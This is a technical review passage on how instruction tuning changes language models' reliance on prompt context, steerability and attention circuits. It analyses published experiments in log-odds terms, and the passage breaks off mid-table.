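A prompt can also contradict something the model learned in training. If the prompt says that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the model can answer from the prompt or from what it learned in pretraining. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. It makes a convenient test because the experimenter knows both candidate answers in advance. In most comparisons of base and instruct models, instruction tuning has made the model answer from the prompt less often, even though it trains the model to respond to what the user wrote.

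Tuning could have this effect in two ways. In log odds, with the prompt's answer on one side and the remembered answer on the other,

log odds of the prompt's answer = w × e − m

where m is the strength of the stored fact, e is the strength of the evidence in the prompt, and w is the weight the model gives that evidence. If the prompt makes no claim, e is zero and only −m remains, so m is the prior here. Raising m lowers the log odds by the same amount for every claim about that fact. Lowering w costs a strong claim more than a weak one.

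### Terse claims and coherent passages

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They stated each false fact in two forms. The terse form is one sentence, such as a claim that Russia's capital is Tokyo, followed by the same sentence with its last word missing. The coherent form adds supporting detail (the Russian government's website lists Tokyo, the seat of government is there), repeats the false answer three to five times, and ends with a question and the start of an answer. The context reliance rate is the share of prompts that the model completes with the false answer. They used 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about athletes and their sports.

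The last column below converts the rates to log odds.

| Model | Claim | Base | Instruct | Change in points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | terse | 0.675 | 0.263 | −41.2 | −1.8 |
| Llama | coherent | 0.983 | 0.954 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | terse | 0.645 | 0.220 | −42.5 | −1.9 |
| Qwen | coherent | 1.000 | 0.878 | −12.2 | at least −3.6 |
| Gemma | terse | 0.870 | 0.369 | −50.1 | −2.4 |
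| Gemma | coherent | 0.997 | 0.992 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Pandere and colleagues argue that if tuning simply made models rely less on context, the effect would be the same however the prompt phrased the false fact. Since the effect nearly disappears when the false fact appears in a coherent passage, they conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow contradictions specifically when they are short and unsupported.

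Unequal drops in these rates don't show that the loss of trust depends on phrasing. A uniform loss would also produce them, because the same shift in log odds changes a rate less when the rate is near 1. Suppose tuning lowered Llama's log odds by 1.8 for every phrasing. Its rate on coherent passages would fall from 98.3% to about 91%, a drop of 7 points, compared with 41 points on terse claims. For Gemma, the same calculation gives a drop of 3 points on coherent passages and 50 on terse claims. A constant shift therefore accounts for most of the contrast in percentage points.

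It doesn't explain all of it, since the actual drops on coherent passages were even smaller. But those figures depend on very few prompts. The Llama base model rejected about 13 of the 764 coherent passages and the instruct model about 35. For Gemma, the numbers were about 3 and 7 out of 870. If we treat the two models' answers as independent samples, Llama's shift on coherent passages could be anywhere from about −0.4 to −1.7, compared with −1.5 to −2.0 on terse claims. So Llama and Gemma show some sign of extra scepticism toward terse claims, but not a strong one.

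Qwen shows the opposite pattern. Its base model accepted all 764 coherent passages, so its log odds have no finite value, but that result is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 0.4%. A shift of −1.9 would raise that rate to 2.5% at most, or 19 prompts, whereas the instruct model rejected about 93. Tuning therefore lowered the log odds of acceptance more for the coherent passages than for the terse claims. This is what a lower w would produce, and the opposite of what Pandere and colleagues conclude.

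The conversion to log odds is rough. A prompt counts toward the rate if the false answer wins by any margin, so the rate only shows how many prompts have log odds above zero. If the log odds vary more among coherent passages than among terse claims, the same shift on every prompt will move fewer of the coherent ones across zero. Llama's −1.8 and −1.0 could then come from identical shifts. Pandere and colleagues compared the log probabilities of the two answers directly, but they also report that result as a rate, which is within 2.6 points of the original. The average difference in log probability would be more useful because it requires no assumption about how much the log odds vary.

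The terse prompt may not measure trust. In ordinary text, a sentence that begins exactly like the one before it often ends the same way, so a base model that writes "Tokyo" may only be continuing a repetition. An instruct model that breaks the pattern may have become less inclined to copy rather than more sceptical. The coherent form differs from the terse one in its supporting detail, its repetition and its question-and-answer ending, so the experiment can't show which of these affected the results.

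### Gating and rewiring

Each attention layer of a Transformer contains many heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Earlier work had found that a few heads in the later layers largely determine whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory when the two conflict. Context heads push the model toward the answer in the prompt, memory heads push it toward the stored one, and many of the most influential heads do some of both. Pandere and colleagues asked how tuning changes this circuit. They say tuning rewires the circuit if a largely new set of heads becomes important, and gates it if the same heads remain important but contribute more or less than before.

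They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would change the gap between the two answers. They then listed the top heads in the base and instruct models and calculated the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both lists by the number in either. For example, two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 0.67. They had decided in advance to count the set of heads as preserved if the overlap was above 0.6 and as replaced if it was below 0.3.

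The overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, so Qwen is right at the threshold. For the 50 most important connections between components, the overlap was 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54, respectively. Random lists would have almost nothing in common. However, the connection overlap depends on the length of the list. It is 0.67 for all three models with the top 10 connections, and no higher than 0.47 for any of them with the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gated the circuit in all three models, though they call the connection result ambiguous for Qwen and Gemma.

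In each of the six models, they also amplified the output of the context heads or the memory heads, replaced it with its average, or set it to zero. All 36 interventions changed the context reliance rate in the direction they had predicted. Suppressing randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed the rate very little on average.

This is good evidence that the same heads matter before and after tuning. But gating could work either by turning up the memory heads, which would raise m, or by turning down the context heads, which would lower w. Converting the effects of the interventions to log odds could help distinguish the two. The table shows the change when Pandere and colleagues replaced the output of five heads with its average.

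| Model | Context heads, base | Context heads, instruct | Memory heads, base | Memory heads, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −1.3 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Qwen | −1.8 | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma | −5.1 | −3.0 | +1.6 | +1.0 |

Suppressing the context heads had about half as much effect in the instruct models as in the base models. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, because the instruct models seldom follow a terse claim anyway, but the difference remains when measured in log odds. By itself, this difference would suggest that tuning lowered w. But suppressing the memory heads also had less effect after tuning, and it should have had more if tuning had strengthened the memory acting through those heads.

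Perhaps the log odds are more spread out across prompts in the instruct models, so the same shift moves fewer of them across zero. Or the change may lie mostly outside these heads. Pandere and colleagues also scored each head's role from −1 for pure memory to +1 for pure context, and the average score moved by less than 0.05 in every family. In Qwen it moved slightly toward context. These small changes are hard to reconcile with their explanation that the heads are reweighted toward memory, given that the behaviour changed by 40 to 50 points.

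Minder and colleagues (2025) found a similar continuity by another method in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. In a fine-tuned model, they identified a single direction in one layer's activity that encodes whether the model follows the context or its prior knowledge. Moving the activity along the same direction also controlled this choice in the base and instruct models of that family.

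### The rise and fall of context reliance during tuning

To find out when the change occurred, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, repeatedly measured how much Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B relied on context while tuning them on three common instruction datasets. One test used altered biographies of 500 real people, and another used passages about invented world events. A third gave instructions that conflict with a famous saying, such as to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

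Reliance on the context rose and then fell. For Llama 2 on one dataset, it went from about 30% to 60% and then back to about 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. On the sayings, it peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks, including one for reading comprehension, kept improving long afterwards. Explicitly telling the model to put the context first did not prevent the decline.

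Llama 2 finished slightly above its starting point, whereas Pandere and colleagues' instruct models were far below their base models. Prompt format may explain the difference. Goyal and colleagues put every question into the tuning dataset's template, which an untuned model has never seen, so part of the early rise may come from learning to answer in that format. Pandere and colleagues used no template and asked only for the next few words, which a base model can supply without tuning.

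Goyal and colleagues then looked for the cause of the decline in the training data. Reliance on false claims about capitals still fell when they removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, so memorising facts that contradicted the test prompts can't be the only cause. A shortage of examples with context can't be the only cause either, because reliance also fell when they kept only the 30% of examples that had some, and when they tuned on a reading comprehension dataset in which the passage always contains the answer.

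The decline in reliance on context nearly disappeared when Goyal and colleagues removed a different group of examples, the quarter whose answers the model could best predict without the context. The decline therefore seems to come from examples in which the context is correct but redundant. For instance, a passage about Einstein's love of the violin doesn't help a model that already knows which instrument he played.

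Goyal and colleagues use a one-layer Transformer to explain why attention to the context rises and then falls during fine-tuning. Early in training, the examples that require the context have the highest loss, so they dominate the gradient and attention shifts toward the context. Once the model handles them well, the gradient comes mostly from examples whose context repeats what the model already knows. The model can reduce its loss on those by attending to the subject of the question, which retrieves the stored fact. Attention to the context also rose and then fell when Llama was tuned, but Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about full-size models.

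In this small network, m and w are not independent. Leaving out minor terms, the log odds of the prompt's answer are

(attention to context) × C − (attention to subject) × S

where C and S are how strongly the context and the subject favour their respective answers. Attention weights add up to one, so whatever the context loses can go to the subject. The same change then lowers the weight on the prompt and strengthens the stored fact. A larger C makes the total shift larger, so the shift isn't constant across prompts and a change of prior alone can't produce it. Training can also increase S directly, as the network memorises the answers in its training examples. An example that required the context at first then becomes redundant.

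The remedies that Goyal and colleagues tried had limited effect. They added examples with false contexts, equal to 10% of the original data, to one of the datasets. This made the model rely more on the altered biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not on the sayings. It also lowered reading comprehension accuracy from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that direct attention helped on the invented events but not on the other two tests.

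### When the prompt is marked as the user's

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that this loss depends heavily on the prompt's format. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model must find one sentence in a long, irrelevant text. No stored fact contradicts the sentence, so a higher m on particular facts should matter little. They compared eight open models with their base versions, with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

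Most of the tuned models did worse than their base models when the template was present, and removing it recovered much of the loss. In the worst case, the base model recalled 100% of the key words, while its tuned version recalled 84.7% with the template and 99.3% without it. The tuned model could evidently still retrieve the words. The recovery was less complete in Llama 2 13B, where recall was 98.9% in the base model, 91.5% in the chat model with the template and 96.1% without it.

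The template also changed where the models attended. Wang and colleagues examined the head in a middle layer that attended most to the user's text. Adding the template reduced its attention to that text and increased its attention to the assistant's. When they artificially raised attention to the user's text in Llama 2 13B, they closed a little under half the gap between the two formats. Performance on questions that require arithmetic on the retrieved facts fell slightly, so attention is probably only part of the cause.

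Like Goyal and colleagues, they attribute the bias to training examples that the model can answer without the context. They measured attention to the user's text and classified only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets as dependent on context. They then added a special token to those instructions and tuned new models. With the token in the prompt, a Llama 2 7B model's recall on the needle test rose from 34% to 70%, though its score for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The gains were much smaller for models that had lost little recall.

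If redundant context teaches a model to rely on memory, training it to answer from supplied context should make it rely on memory less. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) tested this by inserting relevant passages before the target answers and computing the loss on the answers alone. On questions whose passages conflict with stored knowledge, this training raised accuracy over standard tuning from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2 7B. The models also attended more to the passages and less to their own output.

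Without the passage, the same models' accuracy fell to the level of standard tuning or below it. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise report that models trained with context store and use less knowledge of their own. Weaker recall without a passage suggests a lower m, and more attention to the passage suggests a higher w, so the change in training data seems to have moved both. Ordinary tuning would have to move them in the opposite directions to reduce context reliance.

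### Wording and repetition

More recent experiments mostly confirm that tuning reduces reliance on false claims, but the size and sometimes the direction of the effect vary with wording. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, stated 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, such as a firm assertion, a hedged guess, a rumour or a remark addressed to a child. They tested base and instruct models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They counted a model as following the prompt only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one when asked about each.

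Across most wordings and models, the base model followed the false claim at least as often as its instruct version did. The clearest exception was Qwen3 8B, whose instruct version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more than its base version. The reversal isn't a general feature of Qwen models, since Qwen 2.5 3B showed the usual decline in Pandere and colleagues' experiment. Du and colleagues suggest that tuning reduces context reliance because it rewards attention to instructions in the prompt, but rewarding that attention seems more likely to increase context reliance.

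Du and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 1B are more of a problem for the prior-only account. The base version followed the prompt much more than the instruct version when the wording signalled certainty or doubt ("definitely", "might be"), but much less when it named a source, such as an authority or a rumour. A constant shift in log odds would make the same version follow the prompt more for every wording, because converting between rates and log odds preserves the direction of a difference. Tuning must therefore have changed how the model weighs different kinds of claim, unless the two versions' rates cover different prompts. They may, because the study left out facts that a model didn't know and pairs of answers that were inconsistent.

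In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to give higher probability to words already in the prompt. They measured how much a sentence's average log probability per token increases when the sentence is already in the prompt. In a separate test, they measured how often models answered factual questions correctly, with and without a false statement about the subject. The second-to-last column gives the loss of accuracy in log odds.

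| Model | Correct, no statement | Correct, false statement | Fall in log odds | Boost to a repeated sentence, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0% | 29.3% | 1.2 | 2.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 80.8% | 69.0% | 0.6 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4% | 22.4% | 2.6 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 79.2% | 55.3% | 1.1 | 2.14 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.4% | 38.1% | 1.2 | 1.67 |
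| Mistral 7B, instruct | 80.8% | 64.6% | 0.8 | 1.48 |

In the Llama rows, both versions start from the same accuracy, but the false statement lowers the base model's accuracy by more than twice as much as the tuned model's. A change of prior could still explain this difference, because accuracy, like the context reliance rate, depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Tuning may have widened the margin between the correct answers and their alternatives without moving more correct answers into first place, and a wider margin takes more evidence to overturn.

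The last column favours that explanation, because the prompt raised the probability of repeating a sentence by almost the same amount before and after tuning. When a sentence is initially improbable, a change in its log probability nearly equals the change in its log odds, so this result comes about as close as any in these experiments to measuring w × e directly. But the repeated sentences were true and about a different subject from the question, and a tuned model could copy such sentences as readily as before while giving false claims less weight.

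On questions of opinion, tuning had no consistent effect. When the prompt contained opinions, tuning made Gemma's answers less stable and those of Llama and Mistral more stable.

### Stronger memory or less weight on the prompt

Fine-tuning seems likely to both strengthen a model's memory for stored facts and lower the weight it gives the prompt, since neither change alone fits all of these results. Stronger memory fits the nearly unchanged boost to repeated sentences and the finding that models can rely less on context without a chat template while mostly keeping their ability to retrieve. A lower weight on the prompt fits Qwen's large shift on coherent passages and the losses on the needle test, where little in the prompt conflicts with memory. This loss of weight is probably concentrated on text that the template marks as the user's.

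A fairly simple experiment would separate these explanations. It would compare a base model with its instruct version, measuring the log odds of the false answer against the true one on each prompt, first without the claim, then with the claim stated one, two, four and eight times. If tuning only strengthened the stored fact, the gap between the models would already be present without the claim and would stay the same size as the claim was repeated. If tuning only reduced the weight on the prompt, the gap would be zero without the claim and grow with repetition. If tuning also sharpened the model's predictions, both the starting point and the slope would change, so the researcher would need to fit them separately. Pandere and colleagues measured neither the log odds without a claim nor the effect of repetition with the wording held fixed, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

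Tests on invented people and places would help distinguish stronger memory from a lower weight on the prompt. A model has no stored answer about the employer of a person who doesn't exist, so stronger memory for real facts shouldn't change its answer, but a lower weight on the prompt should make it less likely to give the employer stated there. Running both experiments with and without the chat template would show how much of any change depends on the markers. A similar test inside the network would measure how far tuning moves the activity along the direction that Minder and colleagues found. If the distance is the same for weak and strong claims, that would look like the constant shift Bigelow and colleagues produced by steering. If it grows with the strength of the claim, tuning has changed how the model uses the prompt.

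## Loss of the ability to be steered by the prompt

In-context steerability is a model's ability to adopt a perspective, or a distribution of outputs, that the prompt specifies and that differs from the model's default. A model arguably should reject a false claim about an athlete's sport, but it should accept a prompt's description of a user's taste or outlook, because nothing it memorised in training can establish what that user thinks. Fine-tuning often reduces steerability, and a stronger default may or may not be enough to explain why.

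### Eliciting an ability and steering to a new distribution

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Examples can elicit an ability the model already has. A few film reviews labelled positive or negative show a base model that the task is to classify sentiment, and each new review has one right label. Examples can also steer the model by supplying information it could not have had, such as ten answers that a stranger gave to a survey. To predict the eleventh answer, the model has to do Bayesian inference, starting with a broad prior over who the stranger might be and narrowing it with each answer.

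The dataset contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many involve predicting one person's choices, such as film ratings, replies to the World Values Survey or preferences among flights. Others use draws from a random distribution, or interchangeable items such as haikus. Each test prompt describes the task and then gives examples, up to 1,024 tokens.

Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each instruct model and kept the best. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. When the same procedure was applied to eight standard tests of general capability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons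 and lowered it in 2.

A stronger prior could produce this contrast. On a knowledge test, the tuned model's default answer agrees with the examples, so a strong prior doesn't hurt performance. On a survey, the model has to override its default to match the person's answers. But the capability tests don't show that examples still influence the tuned models, since a model that ignored the examples might score just as well.

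### Overconfidence and loss of steering

The table shows how well three versions of Gemma predicted individuals' replies to the World Values Survey, using measures beyond accuracy. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Gemma 3 12B | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
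|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 |
| Instruct | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 1.36 | 42.6% | 0.006 |

Instruction tuning nearly tripled the loss, to 4.10, but lowered accuracy by less than two points. A model guessing evenly among 60 options would have the same loss, and survey questions offer far fewer options than that. When the instruct model is wrong, it typically gives the right answer a probability of only about 0.1%.

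Sharpening may explain this. The prompt in another of the group's tests describes an urn with 1 red, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow balls and asks for the colour of a ball drawn at random. A well-calibrated model gives yellow a probability of 46%. A model that raised each probability to the fifth power and rescaled would give yellow 88% and blue 0.4%. It would have used everything in the prompt but would still do badly on any measure that compares its probabilities with the correct ones. On the urn questions, Gemma's average divergence from the correct distribution rose from 0.071 to 0.185 after instruction tuning.

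Across the held-out tasks and the three model families, the instruct models' multiple-choice loss averaged 2.2 times that of the base models, but their accuracy was only about 1% lower in relative terms. Much of the measured decline in steerability on these tasks is therefore overconfidence. But sharpening the answer probabilities doesn't change which answer ranks first, so it can't explain the 35 drops in accuracy on the full set of tasks. Those drops require a stronger prior, a lower evidence rate or worse knowledge of the possible respondents.

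### The strong-prior hypothesis

Sorensen and colleagues do not establish the cause. They hypothesize that instruction tuning creates priors too strong for examples to override. They also suggest, as possible causes, too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

If strong priors cause the damage, it should be worst when the prompt contains few examples. The published scores are averages over different numbers of examples, but the maximum number varies by task, which allows a rough check. The last three columns show the increase in loss from the base model to the instruct model.

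| Task | Most examples | Answer options | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a political statement | 2 | 7 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 3 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Preferred flight | 9 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| World Values Survey | 21 | varies | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Whether a number belongs to a set | 25 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

For Gemma and Qwen, the damage mostly shrinks as the number of examples grows, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is at most weak evidence, because the tasks with few examples also tend to have more answer options, and an overconfident model makes worse mistakes when there are more ways to be wrong.

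Tuning hardly changed how well the prompt could steer Llama. Arora and colleagues used fitted learning curves from the same two models, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version, to reach their conclusion about real instruction tuning. Their evidence that tuning changes the prior therefore comes from the model family in which tuning harmed steering least.

### How spectrum tuning restores steerability

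Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called spectrum tuning, a form of SFT on prompts full of examples. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by examples in random order, and the loss is computed only on the outputs, such as a person's answers to questions. Training uses each sequence only once, so the model has little chance to memorise particular answers.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best to spread its probability over everything the description allows, then narrow that range to fit the examples as they appear. A fifth of the time, the procedure drops the description, and the model has to infer the task from the examples alone.

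The spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of the 15 multiple-choice comparisons on data sources that the training had not used. Accuracy improved significantly in 3 of the 15 and fell in 2. The training did not make the models good assistants. The spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41% on a test of following explicit instructions, about the same as its base model, while the instruct version scored 81%.

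Those models started from base weights. The group also started from instruct weights, to see whether the same training could repair an instruct model. Relative to the standard spectrum-tuned models (1.00), the average multiple-choice loss was 2.62 for the instruct models, 1.19 for the base models and 1.08 for the repaired instruct models. The instruct models may have kept the ability to be steered, as many of Jain and colleagues' networks kept the ability to count. But the repair used 38,800 sequences, and without a control model that never had the ability, we can't tell whether the training revived it or taught it again.

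Most of spectrum tuning's improvement over the base models seems to come from learning the format and keeping probability on valid answers. When base models were trained on the first output alone, so that nothing in the loss rewarded learning from examples, their average loss still fell from 1.19 to 1.03. Training on a small set of ordinary capability tasks in the same format also brought it to 1.03. The lower loss therefore doesn't show that spectrum tuning taught the models to learn more from each example.

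### Training on one side of a disagreement

Released instruct models differ from their base models in many ways, and the kind of tuning may matter. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) found preliminary signs in small models that safety training reduces steerability while reasoning training preserves it, though Clark steered the models by changing their internal activity rather than by prompting. Dierking and colleagues isolated a single cause by training models only toward one side of a disagreement.

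Their main questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions built on six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a dimension, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The group trained a separate copy of the model toward each side of each dimension, for twelve runs in all. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

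They then measured three things on questions held out from training. Default behaviour is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is how often it follows a firm instruction to answer from a given side. Recognition is how often it can tell which answer fits a stated principle. A question counts as steerable or recognised only if the model gets both sides right. The table gives the averages for Llama, including those after a later repair that trained the models on recognition questions.

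| Llama 3.1 | Trained side by default | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Steerability collapsed just as completely on questions about work and family, two topics that the training left out entirely.

A change of prior could produce this collapse. The steering prompt contains an instruction and no examples, so the amount of evidence is fixed. Suppose the instruction moves the log odds by 4 away from the trained behavior. If the model initially has no leaning on a question, a shift of 1 in the prior toward the trained behavior changes its default, but it still follows the instruction. After a shift of 5, it no longer does. A shift that large would not be surprising, because SFT has no finite optimum.

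The DPO results are consistent with this. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every training strength, but steerability was above 80% with the weakest training and below 25% with the strongest.

The answers the model wrote in its own words also suggest that fine-tuning changed its prior. A separate model rated these answers from 1 to 7, and the table shows their average agreement with the side that training opposed.

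| Llama 3.1, free-form answers | No instruction | Told to take the opposed side | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| After one-sided SFT | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The instruction moved the answers further after training than before. This doesn't show that the prompt gained influence, because ratings are not log odds and a score of 6.3 is near the top of the scale. But the instruction still had a large effect, even though the same models did not follow it on nearly every multiple-choice question.

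The speed of the collapse is harder to explain by a change in the prior alone. In the five dimensions where the base Llama had a clear leaning, steerability fell faster when training went against that leaning. If training only shifted the prior, training against the leaning would first have to reverse it just to reach the point where training with it began, so it should have taken longer to override the instruction. This prediction could fail if the instructions for the two sides differed greatly in strength, but otherwise training must have changed something besides the prior.

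RLHF also reduced free-form steerability, from 6.3 to between 4.3 and 5.5 when averaged over both instructions. The least steerable models came from runs with weak reward pressure, and they were damaged more generally. The KL penalty covered only how the model divided its probability between the two offered answers, so training could lower the probability of both without penalty. In the runs with β at 10, the two answers together kept only 19% of the probability. This is clearly more than a change of prior between two perspectives, but it may be weak evidence about RLHF with a penalty on the whole output.

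### Recognising a view without endorsing it

A model that can't be steered may be unable to identify which answer fits the requested view, or it may identify the answer and refuse to give it. The recognition test distinguishes these cases by having the model choose which option better fits a principle, with a reminder that its own preference is irrelevant. Dierking and colleagues found that the model failed the recognition test on most of the questions where it had failed the steering test. On a smaller set, it recognised both answers but still didn't follow the instructions, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

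This is a problem for the prior-only account. Lowering the prior on collectivism should make a model less likely to speak as a collectivist, but the model should still be able to identify the collectivist option, just as a voter who dislikes a political party can still recognise its manifesto. Failure to identify the option looks more like damage to the likelihoods, or a model that no longer uses the principle.

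The prior-only account could still explain the low recognition scores, because the recognition answers may also be biased toward the trained side. To pass a question, the model has to choose the trained side's option under one principle and the other option under the opposite principle. A strong enough bias toward one option makes that impossible, even if the model's knowledge is intact. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Independent guessing would pass about 25% of questions, but the trained Llama passed only 11%, probably because it often chose the same option under both principles.

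The following invented numbers show why the pass rate can't settle the matter. They are the log odds of choosing the trained side's option.

| Case | Trained side's principle | Opposing principle | Difference | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2 | −2 | 4 | yes |
| Knowledge intact, bias of 6 | +8 | +4 | 4 | no |
| Knowledge lost, bias of 6 | +6 | +6 | 0 | no |

A constant bias cancels in the difference between the two principles, so this difference measures how much the principle still influences the choice. Dierking and colleagues report only pass rates, but they could calculate the difference from the probabilities behind those rates.

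Even if the reply is right, the bias is closer to a habit of choosing certain options whatever the question than to a prior over perspectives in the usual sense, because it affects a question that doesn't ask the model to take a perspective. The training would encourage such a habit. Every training prompt asked what the model would do, so a network that ignored the instruction and always chose the trained side would have done just as well in training. The same was true of Jain and colleagues' counting networks when every tuning prompt named the same letter.

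Recognition and steering are also less tightly linked than the main results suggest. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of the CDEval questions but recognised the answers on only 76%, so on at least 12% it could be steered despite failing the recognition test.

The link was weaker still on a set of American survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The untrained model passed the recognition test on 13% of the political questions and the steering test on 46%. One-sided training raised recognition to 33% but lowered steering to 31%. If steering generally failed because the model had lost recognition, the two measures should not have moved in opposite directions.

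### Restoring recognition

To test the link directly, Dierking and colleagues took the twelve one-sided Llama models and trained them further on only recognition questions, covering both sides. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. That rate stayed at 92% or higher in ten of the runs but fell to 35% in one. The training included no steering prompts, but the recognition prompts are worded similarly, so some of the gain in steerability may be transfer between similar tasks.

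Recognition training may have made the model easier to steer by weakening its prior rather than by restoring its use of the prompt. The default measure could miss this change because it records only which option ranks first. If the bias toward the trained side fell from 8 to 3 in log odds, an instruction worth 4 would start to win, but the trained side would still rank first without the instruction. The free-form answers suggest that the default did weaken, since their average agreement with the trained side fell from 6.1 to 5.4.

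The weaker default seems to be only part of the explanation. The repair also seems to have increased the effect of the instruction, which is a change in how the models use context. Averaged over both instructions, the repaired models' free-form answers scored 6.6 for agreement with the requested side. For the average to be that high, the instruction to take the opposed side must have moved the answers by at least 3.7 points, compared with 3.2 before the repair. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out malformed answers, which were common in a few runs. But the training would be likely to produce a larger effect, because it rewarded the models for choosing according to the principle in the prompt.

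### What a slope would show

An experiment that varied the amount of evidence could separate these explanations. Instead of an instruction, the prompt would contain N answers from a person on the opposing side, with N ranging from 0 to perhaps 100. The researcher would measure the log odds the model gives to that person's next answer, before and after one-sided training.

As with the fitted learning curves, parallel curves would suggest that only the prior had changed, and a gap that widened with N would suggest a lower evidence rate. Sorensen and colleagues could begin to test this without new experiments, because they calculated the loss for each successive example before averaging.

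The recognition test could take the same form, with the model choosing which of two options fits the person who gave the N answers. If the original and tuned models' curves were parallel, training would have added a bias toward the trained option without changing how much the model learns from each answer. If the original model's curve rose while the tuned model's stayed flat, the tuned model would have stopped using the answers as evidence of a point of view, which a change of prior could not explain.

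## Circuits that read the context, before and after fine-tuning

Behavioural experiments show how far a model's output follows the prompt. Researchers can also look inside the network for the components that carry information from the prompt to the answer, and check whether they play the same role after fine-tuning. They have done this for tracking objects, arithmetic, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Many of the same components stay in use after tuning. This gives the prior-only account limited support, because a component can stay in place while its influence on the answer changes.

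### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a part of a network that is sufficient for a particular behaviour. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes the usual picture of the network as a graph. The nodes are modules, such as attention heads and MLPs (the layers that process each position of the text separately), and the edges are the information flows between them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if the behaviour persists when researchers disable everything outside the circuit.

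Activation patching is the main tool for finding circuits. Researchers run the model on two prompts that need different continuations, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which needs "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which needs "is". They save one component's activity on the second prompt, insert it into the run on the first, and measure how far the prediction shifts from "are" toward "is". A large shift means the component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Testing every connection between components this way takes too long in a large network, so many studies estimate the effects from gradients.

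To compare a base model with its tuned version, researchers can find a circuit in one and test whether the same components suffice in the other. They can also patch between the models by running both on the same prompt and replacing one component's activity in the base model with its activity in the tuned model. Because the prompt is the same, any change in the answer must come from what tuning did to that component or to the parts of the network that feed it.

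### Entity tracking and arithmetic

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a task that depends entirely on the context. The prompt lists seven objects and their boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q"), then ends with "Box F contains the". They compared the original Llama 7B with three tuned versions. Vicuna was tuned on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

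They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model, then tested the same heads in each tuned model. They disabled the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over many prompts.

| Model | Whole model, correct | Base model's circuit, correct | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, base | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
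| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

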